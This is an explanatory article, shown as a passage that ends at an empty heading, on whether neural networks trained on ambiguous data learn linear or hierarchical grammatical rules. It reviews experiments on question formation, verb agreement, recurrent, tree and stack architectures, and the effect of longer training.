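# Linear shortcuts and hierarchical rules in language models: how training data can fit both, and which one a model learns

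## How can the same training sentences fit two different rules?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. It learns whatever grammar it has from example sentences, not from rules that programmers wrote. A set of examples can fit more than one grammatical rule, and then the examples alone do not determine which rule the model learns.

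English yes/no questions are the classic example. To turn *My walrus does move* into *Does my walrus move?*, a speaker moves *does* to the front. The rule could be based on word order, moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or on sentence structure, moving the auxiliary that belongs to the main clause. Both rules give the same question for short sentences. They give different questions for certain longer sentences, but if a learner has never seen a question of that kind, none of its examples favour either rule. English speakers all end up with the structural rule. Since the 2000s, linguists and computer scientists have been testing whether neural networks do too, mostly with small artificial languages.

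### Training, and a little grammar

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, the weights. The weights start out random. During training a program works through examples, compares the network's output with the right output, and nudges each weight in the direction that shrinks the error. For a language model the right output is just the next word of the text. If the words are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, the error is the quantity that Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, write as

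−log p(s) = −Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁).

Each word adds a penalty, which is large if the model gave that word a low probability of coming next. Many of the experiments use a narrower kind of training, in which the network reads one sentence and produces another, and only the words of the second sentence add a penalty.

Generalisation is what the network does with sentences outside its training examples, where memory is little help. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained networks on 120,000 sentences from an artificial English that has only 66 words but more than 10¹⁵ different sentences.

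Auxiliaries are helping verbs such as *do*, *does*, *can*, *will*, and negatives like *doesn't*. The experiments use the slightly stilted *my walrus does move* instead of *my walrus moves* so that every sentence has an auxiliary that can go to the front. A relative clause describes a noun, like *who doesn't sing* in *my walrus who doesn't sing*. It has its own verb and auxiliary, so the full sentence has more than one auxiliary that could go to the front.

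Phrase structure is the grouping of words into phrases, and of phrases into larger phrases. In the grammar of McCoy and colleagues, a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. The noun phrase has a word like *my* or *the*, then a noun, then optionally a prepositional phrase (*by the yak*) or a relative clause. The verb phrase opens with an auxiliary. Brackets make the grouping visible:

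[My walrus] [does move]

[My walrus [who doesn't sing]] [does move]

The main clause's auxiliary is the one that begins the verb phrase, however long the noun phrase is. In the longer sentence, the relative clause comes between the subject *walrus* and its verb, an arrangement linguists call centre embedding.

### Two rules for questions, and two for verbs

A hierarchical rule refers to phrase structure. For questions it is "front the main clause's auxiliary". A linear rule refers to word order alone: "front the first auxiliary". Here is what each does to three sentences that Ahuja and colleagues use:

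| Statement | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move. | Does my walrus move? | Does my walrus move? |
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |

The two rules give the same answer on the sentence about the dogs, even though it has two auxiliaries, because its relative clause describes the object and so comes after the main auxiliary. A different auxiliary comes first only when the relative clause describes the subject, as in the sentence about the walrus that doesn't sing. The two rules give different answers on that sentence, which makes it a disambiguating example. A training set with no disambiguating examples is ambiguous, and both rules are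 training-consistent, meaning that each gives the right answer on every sentence in the set.

An ambiguous training set still excludes many rules. "Front the third word" works for *My walrus does move* but fails for *My walrus by the yak does move*, where it would front *by*. "Front the last auxiliary" fails on the sentence about the dogs, where it would front *do*. The experimenters vary the sentences partly to rule out such positional rules, leaving "front the first auxiliary" and "front the main auxiliary" as the two natural candidates.

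Subject-verb agreement has the same ambiguity. In the tense reinflection task, a network must convert a past-tense sentence to the present, such as *My zebra by the yak swam* to *My zebra by the yak swims*. English past-tense verbs like *swam* have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the network must use the other words to choose between *swim* and *swims*. The hierarchical rule makes each verb agree with its subject, while the linear rule makes it agree with the most recent noun. Both rules give *swims* here because *zebra* and *yak* are both singular. For *My zebra by the yaks swam*, the hierarchical rule still gives *swims*, but the linear rule gives *swim*. A noun like *yaks*, which stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor.

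Researchers have built other tasks in the same way. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) includes one in which the network turns active sentences into passive ones. A learner trained on sentences like *her yak amused her newt* could conclude that the object moves to the front or that the second noun does, because *newt* is both. *Her yak by her zebras amused her newt* separates the two rules, because the second noun is now *zebras* and the object is still *newt*.

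### The standard experiment

The usual version of the experiment has 100,000 training examples. Half are transformations, which pair a statement with its question. The other half are copies, in which the network must reproduce the statement unchanged. A marker at the end of the input indicates which task to do. Sentences with no relative clause, or with one on the object, appear in both halves. Sentences with a relative clause on the subject appear only as copies.

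The copies make the test fair. A network that had never seen a relative clause on a subject could reasonably infer that English does not allow them, as McCoy and colleagues pointed out in 2018, and its failure on such sentences would then be no evidence of how it forms questions. Roughly a quarter of the examples in their own training set, close to 30,000, were copies of exactly this sentence type, so the network had seen many such sentences but never one turned into a question. Similarly, in the training data for tense reinflection, sentences with an attractor appear only as past-tense copies, where the verb does not show number.

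Researchers then test the trained model on two sets of examples. The in-distribution test set contains new sentences of the same kinds as the training data, with 1,000 in Ahuja and colleagues' version and 10,000 in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020). The generalisation set contains 10,000 examples of the kind missing from training, in which the model must turn a statement into a question when the statement's subject has a relative clause.

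A learner that always applies the linear rule scores 100% on the in-distribution test set, because the first auxiliary in every question there is also the main one. It scores 0% on the generalisation set, where the first auxiliary is always inside the relative clause and so is the wrong one. A learner that always applies the hierarchical rule scores 100% on both sets. The in-distribution test, which a machine-learning engineer would run by default, therefore does not distinguish the two learners.

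Getting that zero requires choosing the test sentences carefully, because of how researchers score the answers. Networks in these experiments often make mistakes in the rest of a question, such as dropping words or swapping one noun for another. In the 2018 experiments, the best type of network got only about 13% of the withheld questions exactly right. Researchers therefore usually measure first-word accuracy, the share of generated questions that begin with the correct auxiliary. But for *My walrus who does sing does move*, both rules produce a question that begins with *Does*, so a network that had learned the linear rule would be marked correct. McCoy and colleagues therefore left out of their 2020 generalisation set every sentence whose two auxiliaries are identical. They also left out sentences with one singular and one plural auxiliary, where a network could pick the right one just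 by matching it to the subject. The language has only the auxiliaries *do*, *does*, *don't* and *doesn't*, so every remaining sentence pairs an auxiliary with its own negative, either *does* with *doesn't* or *do* with *don't*. Most of their networks began the question with one of the sentence's two auxiliaries over 98% of the time, so a low score can count as evidence for the linear rule rather than just confusion. For tense reinflection, researchers measure main-verb accuracy, the share of sentences in which the main verb has the right form. Both measures have weaknesses that make a high score less conclusive than it looks.

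### Where the design came from

The pair of question rules comes from Noam Chomsky, who used it in his argument from the poverty of the stimulus. He argued that children seldom if ever hear a question that distinguishes the two rules, yet they all learn the hierarchical one, so they must start with a bias towards it. In 2001, John Lewis and Jeffrey Elman tested this argument by training a neural network to predict the next word, leaving questions like *Is the bird that is singing lonely?* out of the training data. After *Is the bird that*, the network correctly predicted an auxiliary.

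Frank and Mathis (2007), in *Transformational Networks*, were not persuaded, with good reason. A network can predict the next word of a question without knowing which statement the question corresponds to, and the two rules are about that correspondence. Other researchers had also shown that counts of neighbouring word pairs are enough to rank the right question above *Is the bird that singing is lonely?* So Frank and Mathis trained their network to turn statements into questions. They used 100,000 sentences, half with a cue to copy the sentence and half with a cue to form a question, and withheld the questions whose subject had a relative clause.

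Their network never produced a correct question of the withheld type, and mostly produced the kinds of question it had been trained on. Following a suggestion by the linguist Bill Idsardi, they then looked only at the first word. Given *A boy who can love some lizards must cough*, a network with the hierarchical rule should begin the question with *must*, and one with the linear rule should begin it with *can*. Across 161 such sentences, the network gave the correct first word an average probability of 0.45, but almost zero when that word was *can*. Neither rule depends on which auxiliary is moved, so the network had not cleanly learned either one.

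In 2018, McCoy and colleagues applied the same design to newer types of network. They trained 100 copies of each type from different random starting weights, for a total of 1,200 networks across both versions of their artificial English. Their 2020 study added tense reinflection. DuSell and Cotterell list eleven later papers that follow up on it.

The design also works on real text. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) ran Wikipedia sentences through an automatic grammatical parser and removed deeply embedded sentences and those with another noun phrase between the subject and its verb. The remaining text essentially fits both agreement rules. The test then uses sentences like *Dogs on the donkey play the cello* and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to *play* or *plays*. Filtering natural text is less precise than writing sentences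 from a grammar, because the parser makes mistakes and languages contain other kinds of agreement that might reveal which rule is correct.

### Why more of the same data would not help

Set the two rules aside for a moment and count. Each of the 10,000 sentences in the generalisation set has two auxiliaries that a learner could front. The training examples include no question of this type, so they fix none of those choices. There are two options for the first sentence, two for the second, and so on, which makes

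2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2¹⁰’⁰⁰⁰

different ways to assign questions to the unseen sentences, a number with 3,011 digits. Every one of these mappings agrees perfectly with all 100,000 training examples. The hierarchical rule is one of them and the linear rule is another. Almost all the others are patchworks that front the main auxiliary here and the first auxiliary there, with no principle behind them.

Adding a million training sentences of the same kinds would not change the number of rules that fit the data. Logically, even a disambiguating example settles only the sentence it contains, which halves the number. It also refutes the linear rule as a general rule, which matters a great deal if the learner works with general rules, but whether it does depends on the learner.

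Machine learning researchers call this situation underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) apply the term to any training procedure that could produce many different models that perform about equally well on new data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. For example, 3 and 7 satisfy x + y = 10, but so do 4 and 6, and checking the sum again does not show which pair is correct. Similarly, testing on more data from the training distribution does not show which of the possible models training has produced.

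Underspecification differs from a more familiar kind of shortcut, in which the intended behaviour would lower the test score. D'Amour and colleagues cite an image classifier for skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they think are cancerous. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on data like the training data. With the question rules, a network could adopt the hierarchical rule without lowering its score on such data, but the training score does not favour that rule over the linear one.

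When two rules score equally well in training, small details of the training run can determine which one a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Within each task, the models were identical except for details such as the random seed, which sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. They performed equally well on ordinary tests but differently on tests designed to probe particular behaviours. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Two networks with the same training performance may compute their answers in quite different ways, and so behave differently once the inputs change.

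If a network picked at random among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ mappings, its first-word accuracy would almost always be within a percentage point or two of 50%. A network that scores 5% on the generalisation set, run after run, is therefore biased towards some mappings over others, and that bias cannot have come from the training examples alone.

Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. A learner needs some bias to generalise at all. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this preference in their 2020 paper with a made-up word. If someone points to a blue triangle and calls it a *blick*, a learner who attends to shape will take the word to mean "triangle", and one who attends to colour will take it to mean "blue thing", though both have seen the same evidence. In a neural network, the bias might come from the way the parts connect, the error that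 training minimises, when training stops, or something nobody thought to vary. As DuSell and Cotterell remark, one could always construct a learner that ignores every hint in its data, so the interesting cases are reasonably simple networks that nobody designed to favour a particular rule.

A score on one task is not enough to identify a network's bias. The network might front the main auxiliary because it has a general bias towards structural rules, or because some frequent sequence of words in the question data leads it to do so. McCoy and colleagues therefore added tense reinflection, a task that uses nearly the same artificial grammar but involves verb agreement instead of movement. A general hierarchical bias should appear in both tasks. If a network follows the hierarchical rule for questions but makes verbs agree with the nearest noun, its behaviour on questions is more likely due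 to something specific to that task.

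## Does a network's architecture decide which rule it learns?

A network's architecture specifies which numbers it stores and how each one depends on the others. In 2020, McCoy and colleagues trained more than 3,500 networks to find out which parts of the architecture, if any, produce a bias towards hierarchical rules. Every part they varied changed the results on questions, including parts with no obvious connection to grammar. The only design that followed the hierarchical rule for both questions and verb agreement had the correct phrase structure of every sentence built into it.

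They started from *Rethinking Innateness*, in which Jeffrey Elman and colleagues argued that people's inborn biases must come from constraints on the brain's wiring, because genes are unlikely to encode rules directly. If so, a preference for structural rules might emerge from low-level design choices that don't explicitly involve structure. Experimenters can test this in artificial networks by changing one such choice and keeping everything else the same.

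### Nine networks that read one word at a time

A recurrent network reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary of it in a list of numbers called the hidden state (256 numbers in these experiments). After each word, it computes a new hidden state from the old one and that word. One recurrent network, the encoder, reads the statement and passes its last hidden state to another, the decoder, which writes the question one word at a time.

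McCoy and colleagues tried three formulas for updating the summary. The simple recurrent network (SRN) replaces every number in the summary at each word. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory unit (LSTM) have gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each old value is kept and how much new information is added. An LSTM also keeps a second list of numbers, the cell state. Engineers often treat GRUs and LSTMs as interchangeable because they perform about equally well in practice.

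They combined each formula with no attention, location-based attention, or content-based attention. Without attention, the decoder receives only the encoder's last summary. With attention, it also receives a weighted average of the encoder's summaries from every point in the sentence. Location-based attention computes the weights from the decoder's state alone, while content-based attention also uses the summaries themselves.

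The researchers trained each of the nine combinations 100 times with different random seeds. The table gives the median first-word accuracy on the generalisation set.

| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | failed in-distribution test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

The SRN without attention kept confusing words of the same part of speech and got almost no ordinary sentences exactly right, so its behaviour on the withheld questions is uninformative. Among the other eight networks, the effect of each type of attention depends on the recurrent unit it is combined with. Switching from location-based to content-based attention lowers the GRU's score from 78% to 17% but raises the SRN's from 43% to 64%.

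The GRU with location-based attention has the highest score in the table, but it did worst of the eight networks on the in-distribution test set, so anyone choosing by that test would have rejected it first. It got 77% of the test sentences exactly right.

Accuracy also varied widely around the medians. For the SRN with content-based attention, first-word accuracy ranged from 17% to 90% across the 100 random seeds, so a single run could look like clear evidence for either the linear or the hierarchical rule. The size of the hidden state and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) also seemed to affect the results, though McCoy and colleagues could not find a pattern in their effects.

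### Counting words

Why would a GRU and an LSTM with the same attention score 78% and 5%? McCoy and colleagues suspected a difference in how the two units store numbers. In simplified notation, each value in an LSTM's cell state changes according to

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

and each value in a GRU's hidden state according to

hₜ = zₜ · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) · h̃ₜ.

Here f, i and z are gates, and g and h̃ are candidate values, which always lie between −1 and 1. The LSTM's two gates are independent. If both are fully open and g is 1 at every word, the cell state counts the words, going 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The GRU's two weights always add up to 1, so each new state is a weighted average of the previous state and h̃, and it stays between −1 and 1. Researchers call this squashing. If z is 0.5 and h̃ is 1 at every word, the state goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. It is 0.9990 after the tenth word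 and 0.9995 after the eleventh, which are hard to tell apart.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained an LSTM and a GRU to recognise strings of *a*'s followed by an equal number of *b*'s, with up to 100 of each. The LSTM was still accurate at 256 of each. The GRU began accepting strings with one *b* too many at 39 *a*'s, well within its training range.

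LSTMs also tend to count when the training data doesn't require it. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, trained networks on a single example, a string of 40 *a*'s paired with a string of 40 *b*'s, and then gave them between 30 and 50 *a*'s. At least 99 of every 100 LSTMs produced exactly as many *b*'s as *a*'s, whereas over 90% of the other networks they tried produced 40 *b*'s every time. But when the training example had only ten letters, closer to the length of the walrus sentences, none of the LSTMs counted reliably.

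McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a network that counts words might find a rule about word order more easily, because counting gives it the words' positions. To test this, they built an LSTM whose two gates had to sum to 1, as in a GRU, a constraint called squashing. They also built a GRU whose gates were independent, as in an LSTM. Both had location-based attention. Adding squashing raised the LSTM's score from 5% to 43%, and removing it lowered the GRU's from 78% to 54%.

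Both changes moved the results in the predicted direction, but squashing explains only part of the difference. The squashed LSTM still fronted the wrong auxiliary more often than the right one, and the unsquashed GRU still scored far above the ordinary LSTM. The GRU without attention is also squashed, yet it scored 1%. The proposed mechanism is also somewhat imprecise, because a network can front the first auxiliary without counting, by storing the first one in the input.

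### The same networks on verb agreement

The results on questions alone could suggest that the GRU with location-based attention and the SRN with content-based attention have a hierarchical bias. The tense reinflection task tested whether they do.

None of the recurrent networks followed the hierarchical rule on that task. The GRU with location-based attention scored 78% on questions but 0% on agreement, and the SRN with content-based attention scored 64% and 0%. No combination that had learned the training task scored above 4%. The networks nearly always produced the right verb but gave it the ending that matched the nearest noun, so the low scores reflect a preference for the linear rule.

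So a general preference for hierarchical rules did not lead two of the networks to front the main auxiliary, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Squashing would not be expected to help with agreement anyway, since tracking the most recent noun requires no counting.

### Early results for transformers

In a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, each layer updates the numbers it holds for every word by mixing in information from other words, instead of keeping a running summary. The weights in this mix depend on what the words are. Information can therefore pass between a subject and its verb in one step, however long the relative clause between them, which might seem to favour structural rules.

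Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, found the opposite. They trained small transformers, GRUs, and LSTMs on four ambiguous tasks, using ten random seeds for each type. On questions, the transformers' median first-word accuracy was 0.03%, the lowest of any architecture in the study, and it barely varied between seeds. Yet the transformers did best on in-distribution sentences. They also followed the linear rule on tense reinflection.

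The other two tasks were new. In one, networks negated sentences, for example turning *The bird will sing because the cat will swim* into *The bird will not sing because the cat will swim*. The training data never showed the negation of a sentence that begins with the *because* clause, so a network could learn to put *not* in the main clause or in whichever clause comes first. Every network put it in the first clause. In the other task, networks translated sentences into a logical notation that shows who did what to whom. In *The boy by the king sees himself*, the hierarchical rule links *himself* to *boy*, and the linear rule links it to the nearest preceding noun, *king*. Transformers and GRUs mostly followed the linear rule. LSTMs without attention gave the hierarchical answer 65.8% of the time, though they had scored 2% on questions in McCoy and colleagues' experiments, so whether an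 LSTM appears hierarchical depends on the task, as it does for the GRU.

Petty and Frank concluded that transformers succeed with real grammar because of enormous training sets, not because of any helpful bias in the architecture. Later work revised this finding by changing the training objective and the length of training. Ahuja and colleagues' transformers, for example, averaged roughly 75% on the same question task.

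A year earlier, Kharitonov and Chaabouni had trained networks on four strings such as *aaaabaaaa*, for which the right output is *b*. The hierarchical rule is "output the middle symbol" and the linear rule is "output the fifth symbol", so the two rules can give different outputs on strings of other lengths. Transformers followed the hierarchical rule perfectly in 69% of runs and the linear rule perfectly in none. LSTMs also tended to follow the hierarchical rule, while convolutional networks, which process a sequence through a small sliding window, followed the linear rule every time.

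Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the conflict with McCoy and colleagues' LSTM results to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. They used a dropout rate of 50%, compared with 10% in the question experiments, and found that their networks shifted towards linear behaviour at low rates. The explanation is plausible, but nobody in either study tested it by raising the dropout rate on the question task. The toy task is also a weak test of hierarchy, because picking out the odd symbol, which involves no nesting, gives the same answer as finding the middle one.

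### Networks in the shape of the sentence

All the networks so far receive a sentence as a string of words. McCoy and colleagues also tried networks whose computations follow the sentence's phrase structure. Take the bracketed sentence

[My walrus [who [doesn't sing]]] [does move].

A tree-structured encoder starts with a list of numbers for each word, then merges neighbours in the order shown by the brackets. It combines *does* and *move* into one list for the verb phrase. Within the subject, it combines *doesn't* with *sing*, adds *who*, and merges the result with *my walrus*. Finally, it merges the subject with the verb phrase to get one list for the whole sentence.

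Not counting punctuation and the task marker, *does* is two merges from the top and *doesn't* is four. A longer subject does not change the distance for *does*. This network can therefore easily express a rule such as "front the auxiliary just below the top", just as a network that reads from left to right can easily express "front the first auxiliary".

The tree-structured decoder works in reverse. It splits the list for the whole sentence into two and keeps splitting the results until it reaches single words. In the correct question, *Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?*, the first split separates *does* from the rest.

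With GRU-style units and no attention, the network with both a tree encoder and a tree decoder fronted the main auxiliary 99% of the time. It produced 69% of the withheld questions with no errors, while every other network in the study was close to zero. It scored 94% on tense reinflection. Using a tree structure in only the encoder or only the decoder was not enough. A tree encoder with an ordinary decoder scored 13% on questions. An ordinary encoder with a tree decoder scored 90%, but that score means little because the network got no in-distribution sentences exactly right.

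A tree-structured network and an ordinary GRU can each learn either the linear or the hierarchical rule. McCoy and colleagues showed this by removing the ambiguity from the training data. They made one training set that included questions formed by the hierarchical rule from statements with a relative clause on the subject, and another that included such questions formed by the linear rule. They made a similar pair for agreement. On questions, both networks learned whichever rule the data supported, with 100% first-word accuracy. On agreement, the tree network reached 99% and the GRU 91%, again for either rule. The difference in architecture affected which rule these networks learned only when the training data fit both.

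But the tree network differed from the others in two ways. Its computation was tree-shaped, and it received information about the correct phrase structure. Two further experiments tested these differences separately. In one, the tree network used a right-branching tree for every sentence, which always splits off the first word from the rest, as in [my [yak [does giggle]]]. In the other, an ordinary GRU received the correct structure as brackets in the text.

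| Network | Questions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRU, plain text | 1% | 4% |
| Ordinary GRU, correct brackets in the text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree network, right-branching trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree network, correct trees | 99% | 94% |

A tree-shaped computation with the wrong trees was barely better than no tree. The brackets helped with questions, but not enough to make the hierarchical rule the more common choice, and they did not help with agreement. The network needed correct trees that determined the order of its computations.

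The tree network received a lot of help. DuSell and Cotterell point out that it was given the correct structure of the output as well as the input, so it had the structure of the right question before producing any words. McCoy and colleagues suggest that children might work out phrase structure from intonation or meaning before they learn to form questions, but their experiments do not test how children would do this.

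Supplying trees also seems to help less with real text. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on 10 million words, mostly transcribed speech. In one version, an automatic parser's analysis of each sentence guided which words the transformer attended to during training. This improved its judgements of questions and of which noun a word like *herself* can refer to. It did not help with the restrictions that make *What did the girl see whether he likes?* ungrammatical, although these also depend on structure.

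### Networks that have to find the structure

If a network needs correct trees, a more interesting design would discover them from the words alone. The Ordered Neurons LSTM (ON-LSTM) is an attempt at this. It ranks the values in its cell state, and a higher-ranked value never changes by a larger proportion than a lower-ranked one. High-ranked values can then persist through a long phrase while low-ranked ones change with every word, which amounts to an implicit tree.

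McCoy and colleagues trained 100 ON-LSTMs. The networks got 93% of in-distribution sentences exactly right but scored 5% on the withheld questions and 5% on agreement, about the same as an ordinary LSTM. Earlier evidence that these networks discover phrase structure may have been misleading. *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) examined the method researchers had used to extract trees from them. The method favours right-branching trees, which resemble English phrase structure closely enough to score well but were the ones that did not help in McCoy and colleagues' experiment. It also extracted trees of similar quality from an ordinary LSTM.

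The Tree Transformer modifies attention with the aim of grouping words into phrases. Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, trained a large Tree Transformer on ordinary text and found little evidence that its groupings were meaningful. The model was at best slightly better than similar transformers at detecting errors that depend on phrase structure.

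Networks with a stack are more promising. A stack stores items like a pile of plates. One can add an item to the top (push), remove the top item (pop), or look at it, but can't reach the items underneath. Many parsing programs use a stack because it suits phrases inside phrases. When a parser reaches *who* in *My walrus who doesn't sing does move*, it can leave the unfinished main clause on the stack and put the relative clause on top. After *sing*, it pops the relative clause, so the main clause is back on top when the parser reaches *does*.

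A differentiable stack performs every action to some degree, so it can be trained as part of a neural network. Training relies on small changes to the weights having small effects on the output, which an ordinary stack prevents because it either pushes an item or doesn't. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to pushing, 0.2 to doing nothing and 0.1 to popping. The superposition stack, the simpler type, computes the three resulting stacks and averages them in those proportions. Training adjusts the probabilities along with everything else, so nobody has to specify when to push or pop.

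What the network reads from the top is, in effect, an average over all the sequences of actions that it could have taken so far:

reading = Σ ψ(π) · v(π) / Σ ψ(π).

Here π is one possible sequence, v(π) is the item it would leave on top, and ψ(π) is its weight, the product of the weights of its steps. A sequence of push, push, pop with step weights 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.21.

In a superposition stack, all these imagined stacks receive the same action probabilities at each word. A nondeterministic stack can give each one different probabilities, depending on its top item and on an internal state. It can therefore follow several analyses of a sentence at once, each with its own next step, and it outputs the stacks' contents separately instead of blending them into one item.

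DuSell and Cotterell put both types into small transformers with five layers and about 200,000 weights, replacing the ordinary attention in one or two layers. Some models had two stack layers because a stack returns items in reverse order, so it is poorly suited to copying a sentence. One stack could analyse the statement, ordinary attention could copy it, and the other stack could organise the question.

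The networks' input contained only words, with no trees or brackets. DuSell and Cotterell trained five copies of each network and measured the average probability that a network assigned to an answer, which is stricter than checking only its most probable answer. The agreement task is a version of tense reinflection in which every present-tense verb takes *do* or *does*.

| Transformer | Whole question, hierarchical | Whole question, linear | First word, hierarchical | Agreement, hierarchical |
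|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stack | 0.5% | 11% | 65% | 15% |
| One superposition stack | 4% | 20% | 33% | 37% |
| Two superposition stacks | 16% | 22% | 70% | 13% |
| One nondeterministic stack | 32% | 2% | 73% | 48% |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 19% | 7% | 86% | 17% |

The transformer with one nondeterministic stack produced the whole hierarchical question 32% of the time and rarely produced the linear one. The tree network produced the hierarchical question 69% of the time, but it used trees that the stack transformer didn't have. The ordinary transformer usually began with the correct auxiliary, but when its whole question followed one of the two rules, it was nearly always the linear rule.

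The improvement in first-word accuracy from 65% to 73% is not convincing, because the standard deviation across five runs was 25 points for the ordinary transformer and 15 for the one with a stack. The whole-question result is more convincing, though its standard deviation was still 19 points.

On agreement, even the best of these networks followed the linear rule slightly more often than the hierarchical one, 52% to 48%. That near-tie also depended on the auxiliaries. In the original version of the task, which uses verbs like *swims* instead of *does swim*, the same design followed the hierarchical rule 6% of the time and the linear rule 94%, no better than a transformer without a stack. So the stack helps with questions, but the agreement results, like the GRU's, don't show a general hierarchical bias.

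### How much depends on the architecture

McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may require syntactic structure in the architecture, at least for a learner trained only on text. The stack results weaken this conclusion for questions, where a network without trees has now done reasonably well. The conclusion has held up better for agreement, where only the tree network, among the designs compared here, clearly learned the hierarchical rule when the rest of the training setup stayed the same.

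Architecture is only one source of a network's bias towards one rule or another. DuSell and Cotterell mention in a footnote that adding weight decay, a routine adjustment that keeps weights small, generally made their networks less hierarchical. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) says that the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights, can also alter the kind of solution a network reaches. It describes matching an architecture to a dataset as still largely trial and error. The ON-LSTM illustrates why, because its designers' intentions were a poor guide to what it learned.

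An architecture's bias also depends on the training task. When Ahuja and colleagues trained GRUs on the question data to predict every word, including the words of the statement, the networks generalised hierarchically. GRUs trained only to produce the output did not, just as in most of the earlier experiments.

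## Do the training objective and the length of training change the rule?

Both the training objective and the length of training affect which rule a model learns, at least on the question task. In 2021, Petty and Frank's transformers almost never fronted the main auxiliary, and Aaron Mueller and colleagues reported similar failures in 2022. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on the same questions and reached an average first-word accuracy of nearly 90%, with some runs close to perfect. They attributed the earlier failures mainly to stopping training too soon, and partly to using too few or too many layers. Ahuja and colleagues then noticed that the successful and unsuccessful studies had also trained their networks to reduce different errors, which nobody had pointed out before.

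### Training long after the test score stops improving

Engineers often stop training when a network's score on held-out examples levels off, which is called early stopping. This saves computing time and helps prevent the network from memorising the training data. On the question task, that score is normally the in-distribution accuracy, which does not distinguish the two rules. Petty and Frank stopped training this way.

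Murty and colleagues trained for longer, using transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers and ten random seeds for each depth. Each run on questions or tense reinflection lasted 300,000 steps, where a step is one update to the weights after a small batch of examples. With the batches of eight that Ahuja and colleagues later used, that would be 24 passes through the 100,000 training examples.

At the best depth, the transformers averaged less than 40% on the withheld questions when early stopping would have ended training. By the end of training, they averaged nearly 90%. On tense reinflection, the average rose from less than 50% to nearly 80%. In-distribution accuracy had long since plateaued, so the ordinary test score gave no sign that the networks were still changing.

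Murty and colleagues called this late improvement structural grokking, after an effect that Alethea Power and colleagues had found on small algorithmic tasks, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly and only much later starts to get new ones right. A transformer that has not yet grokked the question task already forms correct questions from new sentences of a familiar kind. Later in training, it changes which auxiliary it fronts when the subject has a relative clause. Murty and colleagues describe this change in the same terms as the original grokking, as a shift from memorisation to generalisation, but that doesn't fit very well because the transformer had already learned some rule.

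The effect also appeared on a task that used nested brackets instead of English. In runs of 400,000 steps, the transformers learned to continue strings with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The test strings had patterns of opening and closing that never occurred in training, and the transformers had to choose the type of closing bracket that matched one opened at least ten symbols earlier. Accuracy on these strings kept rising after in-distribution accuracy had levelled off.

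### Too shallow and too deep

Murty and colleagues counted how many of the ten seeds at each depth ever got above 80% on the generalisation set. The counts formed an inverted U, with most seeds succeeding at an intermediate depth and few or none succeeding in the shallowest and deepest networks. Petty and Frank had used three layers, and Mueller and colleagues had used either very shallow networks or ones with twelve layers, so they may all have been working at unfavourable depths.

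The count is generous because a run that reached 80% and then fell back still counts as a success. The averages of nearly 90% and 80% also come from the best depth for each task, which the researchers needed the generalisation set to identify. An engineer with only ambiguous data could not have identified it.

Murty and colleagues checked whether the size of the weights could explain why depth matters, because earlier work had linked weight size to grokking, but the weights grew at every depth. Networks of the best depth did, however, score highest on a measure of how tree-like their computation is.

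*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) tests shallow networks more directly. It compares transformers with one and two layers of attention on identical randomly generated grammars, so chance differences between grammars cannot favour either. On one family of grammars, both networks improved at the same rate early in training. Later the one-layer network stopped improving, while the two-layer network reached the lowest error that the full context allows. This happened where learning proceeds in stages, from lower to higher levels of the grammar. For sparser grammars, the second layer made no difference. A network may therefore need enough layers to build the intermediate phrases before it can use the larger ones. That does not explain why ten layers should be worse than six, nor does Murty and colleagues' study.

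### Which words count as errors

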